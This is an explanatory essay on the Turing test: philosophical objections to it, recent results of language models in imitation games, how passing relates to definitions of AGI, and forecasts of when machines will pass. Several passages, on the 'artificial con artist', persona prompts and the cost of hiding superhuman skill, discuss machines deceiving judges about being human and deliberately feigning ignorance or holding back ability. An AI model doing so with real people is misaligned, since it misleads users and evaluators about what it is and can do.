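Block's main argument is that being able to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence. This argument also challenges the third premise. He describes a machine that could answer anything a judge might type in an hour but would still, he says, have "the intelligence of a toaster".

The machine's programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it for that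 point in that conversation.

Block compares this to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns of his method stops thinking of him as a genius, although his moves are as good as ever. Block thinks our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for good performances that merely echo someone else's intelligence.

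Nobody could build the lookup machine. Block uses an admittedly arbitrary figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller version stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's 50 sentences add to the number of possibilities, but this still gives 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Even a five-minute game with four sentences from the judge would require 10⁶⁰ conversations, and Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

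Block replies that his machine only has to be conceivable. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, you could reject the definition without having a better one. Likewise, a single conceivable machine that converses sensibly without intelligence refutes the claim that intelligence is just the ability to converse sensibly. He adds that a simpler machine, combining fewer stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions.

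*Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with Block about why the machine isn't intelligent, and argues that the reason is its linguistic behavior, not its inner workings. If that is right, a good enough test of behavior should expose the machine. A judge could ask about last week's news, which the programmers couldn't have known, but Block replies that Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either. The judge could tell the machine the news and ask for its opinion, but the machine's list of conversations already includes every one in which a judge does that. It is hard to find a typed question that would expose the machine.

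Block's argument refutes the definition of intelligence as the ability to pass the test. It is weaker against Turing's modest conclusion, because nobody could build the table. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers, far too few to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, so it must have some way of producing sensible replies to conversations that nobody foresaw. Block himself says that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had made it. A language model may repeat someone else's joke from its training text, but most of its conversations are new.

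The third premise needs a qualification, though. The same answers can be better evidence of thought in a person than in a machine, because we know roughly how people produce answers and can rule out most ways to cheat. With an unfamiliar machine, the judge has to rule them out by asking enough varied questions, or someone has to examine how the machine works.

### The Chinese room

Block objects to one way of passing the test. The philosopher John Searle argued more broadly in 1980 that no program, however it works, is enough for understanding. Turing's conclusion requires a reason for treating people and machines differently, and Searle offered one.

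Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man compares the shapes of the characters with those in the rule book, follows its instructions and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers to the questions. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer programmed with the same rules also just handles symbols, so running the program can't by itself give the computer any understanding either.

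The main reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. After all, no single brain cell understands English. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

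Defenders of the reply don't accept this. The man couldn't tell you in English what the last question was about, but you would get the right answer if you asked in Chinese. You would expect this if his head contained two separate bodies of knowledge and he could use only one of them in English. The dispute is over whether the second counts as understanding, and the thought experiment doesn't settle it.

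The example is also less intuitive at a realistic scale. LLaMa-3.1-405B does roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word, which would take a man about 26,000 years at one per second. Most people feel sure that there is no understanding in a room where a man leafs through a book, but their intuition deserves less trust here because they have no experience of a process like this one.

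Even if Searle is right, his argument does not show that a machine cannot reason. The Chinese room could produce a correct proof that a mathematician could use. Someone who defines thinking as the ability to work things out may therefore accept the whole argument and still say that the room thinks.

### Whether fooling people is the right goal

In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied Turing's proposal with a toe-stepping game. A judge puts a foot through an opening in a wall and has to guess whether a man or a woman on the other side has stepped on it. A box that drops a rock on the foot then takes the man's place. Even if the judge guesses wrong as often with the box as with the man, it would be absurd to conclude that the box has any of the man's abilities except the ability to hurt toes.

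Turing could answer that conversation tests far more than toe-stepping does. But Gunderson also had a better example, the American legend of John Henry, a railroad worker who competes with a steam drill. Gunderson observed that the drill's success showed that digging tunnels doesn't require muscles, not that the drill had them. A machine that converses as well as people might likewise show that conversation takes less thought than we supposed.

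In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford attack the test as a goal for AI research. They object that the machine must not only talk like a person but also work out how to give a human impression, hide any talent that people lack, and persuade the judge that the real person is the machine. They mention a Loebner Prize winner that deliberately mistyped words and then backspaced to correct them at human speed. They conclude that research aimed at the test would produce "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence.

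They also doubt that the test measures a human quality. Because the judge must call one of the two witnesses a machine, being human can't guarantee success. If both witnesses were people, one would still fail. People lost most of their games against GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, and nobody concluded that those people couldn't think.

Hayes and Ford compare AI with flight. For centuries inventors copied birds' feathers, beaks and flapping wings, which made sense when nobody knew which of these mattered. Progress came when they stopped imitating birds, and adding a beak to a modern airplane would only make it worse. AI programs are often useful because they are unlike people, and a program that had to hide its speed at arithmetic to pass as human would be less useful as a calculator.

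This is a strong argument about what to build, but a weaker one about what a pass would show. Typing errors won't help a program explain why a joke is funny, just as feathers won't make a brick fly. To fool a judge who asks hard questions, a program needs real ability as well as tricks. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defends indistinguishability as a scientific criterion. That defense is more convincing for a long test with determined judges than for a few minutes of small talk, in which a good disguise may be enough.

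### Questions that only a human life could answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent. But he thinks the test is useless because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers can't agree on a definition of flying, so they decide to certify that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. French argues that Turing's test is similarly narrow because it tests for thinking like a human. This doesn't refute Turing, who claimed only that passing was sufficient to show that a machine thinks, but the test would be of little use for identifying intelligent machines if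 none of them could pass it.

French would expose the machine with what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations that people form over a lifetime. The day before the test, the judge puts the questions to a sample of people and averages their answers. During the test, the judge asks both witnesses the same questions and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the average is the human.

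Some of these questions measure reaction times. People recognize "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The difference is a fraction of a second, so a chat program with built-in delays would hide it.

A judge could use French's rating questions in any chat. For example, the judge could ask how plausible, on a scale from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French expects people to find the cereal name awful because it brings to mind words like "ugly", "blob" and "bog". (A judge today would need a different name, since "blog" has become a word.) "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits a teddy bear, though not a glamorous film star. Other questions use familiar words, such as "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" or "Rate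 grand pianos as wheelbarrows".

French argues that banning such questions wouldn't help the machine, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. It seems fair to ask how funny a joke is or which of two lines of poetry is more beautiful, but nobody can answer these questions from definitions alone.

In 1990 French saw only two ways for a machine to acquire these associations. It could live as people do, or programmers could enter the associations one by one, which is hopeless because people can always make up new words. Training on human text is a third way, because the writers' associations influenced the words they put together. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding places, as French says, but children's stories might. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics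 from a large collection of text.

French's scoring rule might even favor a language model. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the average by 2 points, while a model that has learned what people typically say misses the average by only 1 point. Over 50 unrelated questions, the model's ratings would almost always be closer to the average overall than the person's, so the judge would pick the model as the human. A better judge would be suspicious of a witness whose opinions were so typical, but a prompt could give the model a few unusual opinions.

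The case for experience is stronger for things people rarely write about. French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that subcognitive questions can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. A judge might ask both witnesses to balance a shoe on one forearm while typing and report what went wrong. A person can try it, while a model without a body has to invent an answer. But the invented answer may be convincing, and questions about human experiences were among the least useful in the five-minute games.

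Zhang and colleagues' classifier was better than people at telling human word associations from a machine's, so the associations may still differ a little. This partly supports French's idea that associations can reveal a machine. It doesn't support his stronger claim that a machine must live a human life to get them right, because a model trained on more text, or trained better, might remove the difference. If a machine without a body ever passes a rigorous test, French will have to either call it intelligent or withdraw his claim that passing is enough.

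### What today's language models have passed

Jones and Bergen now regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems rather than a direct measure of intelligence. They suggest that in 1950 a lack of intelligence was perhaps the main thing that would have given a machine away. Since then computers have become good at chess and arithmetic, and judges now look for other differences, such as personality and style.

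The persona prompt provides the best evidence for the view that the test doesn't measure intelligence. Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play roughly doubled its win rate but didn't change its underlying knowledge or ability to reason.

Jones and Bergen still count a pass as one piece of evidence about intelligence. They argue that superficial faults can make a model fail but that tricks alone can't make it pass, because it has to seem more human than a real person. They are right that slang wouldn't let a program pass if it couldn't follow the conversation. But once a machine can follow it, style may decide most short games, and a higher win rate is then weak evidence that one machine is more intelligent than another.

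Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, thinks there are many Turing tests, so it is a mistake to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing test. He divides the tests by the kind of judge. Credulous judges have a friendly conversation and either can't tell the machine from a person or don't try. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for the abilities they consider part of intelligence. He concludes that language models have passed with credulous judges and failed with incredulous ones.

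The first half of this verdict is well supported, though the judges in the experiments were at least trying to find the machine. The second half is untested, since no published test has combined expert judges with long questioning of a recent, well-prompted model. Rapaport's incredulous judges also compare the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human, who has most or all of the abilities on their list. This standard is much stricter than Turing's, and many ordinary people might not meet it.

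His own list has eighteen items, including making and carrying out plans, acting without a prompt, remembering earlier conversations, revising beliefs and caring about truth. He wrote it in January 2026 and warned that models might already have some of these abilities. Parts of it are now out of date, since AI agents plan and carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Other items, such as real curiosity or caring about truth, are hard to establish from a conversation, because a machine could say the right things without having either.

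Rapaport doesn't think the list decides whether a machine counts as intelligent in Turing's sense. He compares the test's judge to one in a cooking contest, whose verdict depends on personal taste as well as on the dish. He thinks Turing was interested in how we would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, and predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport believes that the public now does speak this way, while educated opinion remains divided. But a change in how people use a word can't show that a machine understands anything, and Rapaport explicitly leaves consciousness out of his account. In practice, he worries that people will trust what a machine tells them because it talks like a person.

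Others would drop the test. In *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (The Skeptic, September 2026), Richard Glover, who works in information technology, complained that people treat it as a "magical talisman" that will reveal when a language model is about to become dangerously powerful. He wants a new benchmark for machine intelligence that reflects what researchers have learned about computers and the brain since 1950. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, had already urged researchers to build computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

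Researchers can now test a machine's intelligence more directly by giving it problems to solve than by having judges talk with it. But its score on those problems can't show whether people would recognize it as a machine in conversation, so judges are still needed to test that.

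## How human-like conversation relates to artificial general intelligence

The prediction market Manifold uses *AGI When?*, its question about a high-quality Turing test, to set the "Big Clock" on its AI page. The question's name suggests that its creator considered passing the test the same, or nearly the same, as reaching AGI.

### Why people treated the two as one milestone

For decades it was sensible to assume that a machine that could converse like a human would have general intelligence. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* gives the usual reasoning that humans are intelligent, so anything that can imitate them well probably is too. There was also no obvious counterexample, because no program could hold an open conversation, and a program that played excellent chess could do nothing else.

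*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces the use of the Turing test as a practical benchmark back to Weizenbaum, who in 1966 called his experiment with ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test". This use became dominant in the 1990s, when judges assessed programs every year in Loebner's contest.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defends a newer version of the link between conversation and general intelligence. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), he thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that the ability to do it brings much broader abilities. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model with this knowledge can attempt requests that nobody trained it for. In humans, language is a separate faculty, and people who lose the ability to speak after brain damage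 may still do math and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had already arrived.

That argument is about breadth, but a system can be broad without being good at much. Musser describes generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest large language models were general but barely articulate. Whether a machine that converses like a person counts as AGI therefore depends on how broad and capable an AGI has to be.

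### Three definitions of AGI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Nearly every human can pass for a person in conversation, so a literal reading would make this ability part of AGI, though "pretty much" allows exceptions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition isn't really general, because it takes humans as the standard and leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It argues that definitions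 based on learning have a clearer measure in how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more exactly, as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ..." Following a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests, it divides cognition into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, math, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

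These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may rely on prompting to show its abilities. The dispute over persona prompts involves a similar question.

Metaculus builds the Turing test into its definition. One of its questions asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduce the criteria, with small differences. A single system must be able to:

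- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files, and judges ask difficult questions meant to favor the humans and unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields of expertise;
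- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

The system has to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answers to the questions or name objects while it builds the car. A bundle of specialized programs doesn't qualify. This condition matters because companies now announce results that involve several models. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet checked it. According to the company, an unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the other model's ability.

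The rules for settling the question are looser than the criteria. The system must pass the Turing test "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough. The question can also be settled if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. So Metaculus could declare that AGI had arrived even if no one had run the two-hour test.

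### Cases where conversation and ability come apart

The table sorts systems by whether they pass in short chats and by how able they are.

| | Limited or very uneven ability | Expert ability in many fields |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can't reliably pick it out in a short chat | GPT-5 with a persona prompt | Perhaps a late-2026 model with a persona prompt (untested) |
| Judges usually pick it out | ELIZA | Probably a late-2026 model in its default style (untested) |

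With a persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its fifteen-minute games, yet by Hendrycks and colleagues' measure it was little more than halfway to AGI. Its worst weakness, storing new memories, hardly matters in a chat of that length because the whole conversation stays in the model's input. A person with severe amnesia might also get through fifteen minutes of small talk without anyone noticing the condition.

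GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, but judges still called it human in 54% of five-minute chats, compared with 67% for real people.

Agüera y Arcas could answer that these models were general, so they are not counterexamples. But by his standard GPT-4o was also general, and it won only 22% of its games without a persona prompt. If every large language model since 2023 counts as AGI, then some AGI systems pass the test and others fail, and we still can't use the test to determine which systems are general.

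The lower right corner of the table filled up only recently. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

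Another measure of expert ability is the length of the tasks a model can finish. The evaluation organization METR rates each task's difficulty by how long people took to finish it, then has models attempt it. On METR's original set, the length of the tasks the leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential gains continued on tasks with checkable answers.

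None of this makes the models AGI by the definitions above. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level math benchmark but 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs. It does show how far a model's expert ability can exceed its ability to pass as human. No three-party test of these models has been published, and AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Astra's performance in the imitation game. But older models did badly without a persona prompt, and greater expertise gives a judge more signs that the model is a machine.

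A model's abilities can show that it isn't human. Suppose a judge asks one hard question from each of six unrelated fields, such as maritime law and organic chemistry, and one person in ten could answer each question. If knowing one field doesn't make a person more likely to know another, about one person in a million could answer all six, so a model that answers them all is easy to identify as a machine. It may also write a thousand words in a few seconds, while a person typing 40 words a minute would need 25 minutes. If the judge asks, it will probably say that it is an AI.

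These cases show that a machine with AGI would not necessarily pass as human by default. It might still pass if someone asked it to try, since a developer can fix most of these problems by prompting the machine and delaying its replies.

### Ng's test of work

In *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, published in January 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed testing machines through work instead of conversation. In his Turing-AGI Test, the subject is either a machine or a skilled professional, and has a computer with internet access, a web browser and programs such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call center operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

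Ng likes that the judge in Turing's test can ask for anything, and he keeps that feature. Companies can tune their models to a benchmark with fixed questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He drops the requirement to seem human because developers mainly want systems to do useful work rather than fool judges. He also hopes that systems fail at first, because he thinks a public competition in which every system fell short would weaken claims that AGI is only months away.

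This is a better test of AGI than a chat, partly because it lasts for days. A new employee has to remember what they learned on earlier days, so passing it requires the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked. A fifteen-minute conversation can be held without that memory.

A machine could pass Ng's test and still be far from general, because Ng doesn't say how many jobs it must do, and one job is a small sample of all intellectual work. A system that can match skilled people in 80% of remote jobs would pass a test of one randomly chosen job 80% of the time, but a test of ten such jobs only 11% of the time. A single pass would be especially weak evidence of generality if the judge happened to choose call center work, which companies have good reason to automate first.

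Several days are also too short to judge work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as choosing a research direction. Current models are weakest at this kind of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came close to an acceptable standard. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

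The gap between tidy tasks and real jobs may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But the gap is a reason to run Ng's test rather than infer its result from benchmarks.

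A reader discussing *The Batch*, Ng's newsletter, raised a different concern about whether people can design tasks new enough to keep a machine from relying on known patterns. This matters less here than it would for a test of pure reasoning, because most human jobs consist largely of known patterns, and a machine that handled them all would have done what Ng asks.

By design, the test does not measure whether anyone can tell the machine from a person. A call center agent that solved every problem would pass even if each caller knew within two seconds that it was a machine. A caller who wanted to talk to a person, or a bank worried about fraud, would learn nothing from the result.

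Mustafa Suleyman suggested another economic test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. A million dollars is easier to verify than good work, but a system could earn it through luck or one narrow scheme.

### Why hours of free questioning might still require general ability

The cases that separate conversation from ability all involve short chats or machines that aren't trying to pass. A defender of the link can accept every one of them and argue that it holds for the strictest tests:

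1. For nearly any thinking skill that ordinary people have, a judge can set a task in conversation that requires it.
2. The machine doesn't know in advance which tasks the judge will choose.
3. If it lacks a skill that people have, it will do noticeably worse than a person on some of those tasks.
4. So a machine that reliably survives hours of such questioning, from many good judges, lacks few or none of these skills.

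In two hours, a judge can teach both witnesses an invented game and play it with them, or ask them to plan the seating for quarreling relatives at a wedding and then change the guest list. The judge can send a photograph of a cluttered kitchen and ask what the cook has forgotten. Under Metaculus's rules, the judge could also send a recording and ask why the speaker sounds annoyed. A machine built for small talk would fail quickly, and a developer could prepare a machine for every task only by making it good at thinking in general.

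Mitropolsky and colleagues turn this into a formal comparison between any two agents, A and B. B acts as the judge and meets either another copy of itself or A pretending to be B. If B can do almost no better than guess which one it has met, A has matched B as far as B can tell. The comparison is usefully asymmetric because a weak agent can't show ability it lacks, while an able one may be able to hold back.

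Step 1 is weaker than it looks because a conversation can't test everything. A machine could pass a two-hour conversation without any long-term memory, since that much text fits easily into a modern model's input. Judges could test long-term memory by spreading the questioning over several weeks and clearing the conversation between sessions, but neither Metaculus nor the Kurzweil–Kapor wager requires this.

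Step 3 also has a limit. A machine only has to do as well as the people it competes with, and Kabbach stresses that Turing's test is about average rather than exceptional human intelligence. Most people can't diagnose a rare disease or check a proof, so a witness who can't do either is still believable. A machine could therefore pass for an ordinary person for two hours and be useless as a doctor or mathematician. If all the human witnesses were specialists who had to demonstrate their expertise, the machine would need a specialty too, but only the one it claimed.

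With those limits, the argument is convincing. A machine that repeatedly passed such a test, with capable judges and a demanding pass mark, would very probably have the general abilities of an ordinary adult. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by AGI, though their definition also requires long-term memory and a good education. Such a machine would still fall well short of one that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

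### The cost of hiding superhuman skill

The argument is only that passing the test indicates general ability. A machine with AGI might still fail, because it has to hide whatever it does better than people. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that critics of the Loebner Prize spoke of "artificial stupidity".

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, reading, writing and reacting quickly count toward AGI, but in a Turing test that speed is a fault that someone has to hide by adding a delay.

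One can reply that hiding a skill is a skill that a general system would easily have. Teachers know which mistakes beginners make, and a good novelist can write a foolish character. Both require understanding what other people know and believe, which is one of the reasoning abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. A machine also needn't simulate ignorance perfectly if people's knowledge is patchy, since few judges could say exactly what a 40-year-old electrician ought to know about the French Revolution.

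This reply works for a few questions, but over hours of expert questioning the machine has to feign ignorance consistently, fail at the problems people fail at, and make the kinds of mistakes people make, while the human witness only has to answer. A spy who has learned a country's language and history perfectly might still slip, after three hours with people who grew up there, on a children's song or on how much a bus ticket used to cost. Nobody would conclude from this that the spy lacked general intelligence. Similarly, a general system could be better than people at almost everything except passing as human, and its developers may see no reason to train it for that.

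### Transforming the economy while still recognizable

Some forecasters think an adversarial Turing test is a poor milestone for what they care about, because judges might still be able to recognize an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An employer who pays for a working program or a correct diagnosis doesn't need to believe that a person produced it.

Milestones based on work avoid the problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI systems and have no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A system could reach this point even if people could easily tell it was a machine.

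AI may already have substantially changed one industry, AI development, without having to pass for human in it. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. The speedup estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

A machine could also pass a two-hour test but have little economic effect if it cost more than a human worker, if regulators kept it out of most jobs, or if it could talk well but not carry out long projects. Forecasters who want to measure economic change directly can use GDP growth or a jump in world energy consumption. These measures are harder to dispute than a judge's verdict, but they would probably lag behind the technology.

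Metaculus's combination of criteria is a reasonable compromise for making sure that a system is general, since few narrow programs could talk for two hours, assemble a model car, answer exam questions and write code. But the system has to meet all four criteria, so the date depends on whichever it meets last. A system that can do nearly all office work doesn't qualify if judges can still recognize it by its sense of humor, or if it can't reliably handle the model car's small screws. The question could remain open for years after AI has begun to do most of the work people mean by AGI, unless a developer's statement or the committee's vote settles it earlier.

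## Forecasts of when people will no longer be able to tell

Forecasts of when machines will pass for people range from "already" to 2052 or later, but most of these dates are for different tests. Machines already pass by the standard of Rao's headline, which is based on chats of five and fifteen minutes. Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a test with two-hour interviews, and Turing's date of 2052 or later was for one in which any question was allowed. Someone who accepts the headline can still believe either of the later dates. Forecasters considering the same test also disagree, but often about whether anyone will run it rather than what machines can do.

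### Turing's "at least 100 years"

In a discussion that the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952, Turing said a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance with no questions barred. He was answering Max Newman, who had just said he would like to be there for the match between man and machine, and perhaps to make up some of the questions. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) prints a transcript.

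The script Copeland used carries a note that nobody had checked it against the broadcast version. This could matter because Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum that all four speakers departed from the original script before the broadcast, Turing most of all. But she quotes the same remark as one Turing made on the radio, so he seems to have kept it.

Turing's 1950 forecast was that average judges would be wrong 30% of the time after five minutes. In his 1952 remark, he specified neither a time limit for the questioning nor a percentage. Copeland restates the remark as a prediction that before 2052 no machine will fool a jury as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. That is a stricter standard than Newman's, who asked when a machine would "stand any chance".

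Read literally, Turing's forecast may already have been wrong. The judges in Jones and Bergen's games could ask almost anything, and most were not experts on machines, as Turing wanted. GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt did much better than stand a chance. But Newman was a leading mathematician who had just offered to write questions himself, so Turing was probably picturing something harder than four messages of small talk, in which case his forecast is still open.

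Turing gave no reason for choosing a century. Later in the discussion he said that what matters is how much information a machine can store, and that the Manchester computer could store half a million digits. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson replied that the brain has at least ten thousand million cells, so matching it would take 20,000 such machines. Ten thousand million binary digits is 1.25 gigabytes, far less than a cheap phone holds now. Either Turing badly underestimated how fast storage would grow, or he expected something other than storage to cause the delay. He did tell the others that his own experiments in teaching a machine had needed a great deal of intervention because the machine learned so slowly.

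### Kurzweil's case for 2029

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalls that about a thousand people came to a conference at Stanford on the subject. They agreed that it would happen but on average expected it to take a hundred years. His argument, which he has repeated with small changes ever since, goes roughly like this:

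1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially and will go on doing so.
2. Doing what a person does takes about a trillion calculations per second, which will be cheap by 2029.
3. Researchers will learn enough about how the brain works to write programs that think like a person.
4. So by 2029 there will be a machine that can pass.

The first premise has held up very well. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, Kurzweil compares a 1939 computer, which did 0.000007 calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, with a recent Nvidia chip that does half a trillion. That is about 56 doublings, or one about every eighteen months.

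The second premise also looks good, perhaps by luck, since Kurzweil's figure is about right for running a system that passes as human in short chats. LLaMa-3.1-405B does about 800 billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word, so it needs roughly 0.7 trillion calculations per second to write at 40 words a minute. Other models need more or less, and training the model took vastly more computation.

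But the price of computing isn't enough to predict a date. The biggest supercomputers reached a trillion calculations per second in the late 1990s, but nobody knew how to make one hold a conversation. Kurzweil's third premise was supposed to supply the missing method. *How hard should the Turing test be?* summarizes his side of the 2002 bet as the claim that reverse-engineering the brain would make human-like programs possible. Developers instead got human-like conversation by training networks on text, without first finding out how the brain does it.

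So Kurzweil was right about the growth in computing but wrong about the method. He may have been lucky. A more generous reading is that once computing is cheap enough, somebody will find a method, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which. Kurzweil now makes this argument himself, telling his TWiT interviewers that the growth in computing explains why large language models arrived when they did.

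Kurzweil has kept to his forecast of 2029. He told Science Friday in 2024 that machines would probably pass the test before then. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying on the podcast *Moonshots* that people "really won't be convinced in 2026", might be in 2027 or 2028, and will all accept it by 2029. A Hungarian news report from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reports that he still predicts about 2029.

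The *Moonshots* remark is about AGI, though, by which Kurzweil means expertise in thousands of fields. He has always expected AGI to arrive at the same time as a machine that passes the Turing test. But such a system could arrive on schedule without winning him the bet, if judges recognized it by how much it knew. He also doesn't claim that short chats have already won it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said while discussing language models that he didn't think a fifteen-minute test would be enough.

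### Kapor's case against

Kurzweil's opponent, Mitchell Kapor, rested his side of the bet on what a machine lacks. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, his argument is roughly the following:

1. People have bodies, senses and emotions, and these shape what they think and say.
2. A computer has none of these, so it can't have human experiences.
3. Most of what people learn from experience is tacit. Nobody writes it down, so a machine can't pick it up by reading.
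4. A smart judge who asks about such experiences will therefore expose the machine.

The first two premises are still plausible. Language models have no bodies, and nobody has shown that they feel anything. But the judges in the wager see only text, so a lack of experience matters only if it affects what the machine writes.

The third premise, which connects experience to the text, has held up worst since 2002. People have written a great deal about hangovers, hot sand and the death of a parent. Each account is incomplete, but a model trained on thousands of them can combine their details. Such experiences did little to help judges tell machine from human in the five-minute games or the Finnish test.

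In one small pilot study, rock climbers found ChatGPT-4, now an old model, unconvincing about fear and the body. This gives Kapor's view some support, but the gap is much narrower than the one he described, which he expected to cover nearly everything people know from experience.

His conclusion could still be true, because he had in mind a smart, determined judge with two hours to expose the machine. Nobody has tested a recent model that way. A trader commenting on *AGI When?* also points out that Kapor's text is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. Kapor wins if the judges in 2029 recognize the computer because it is too clever.

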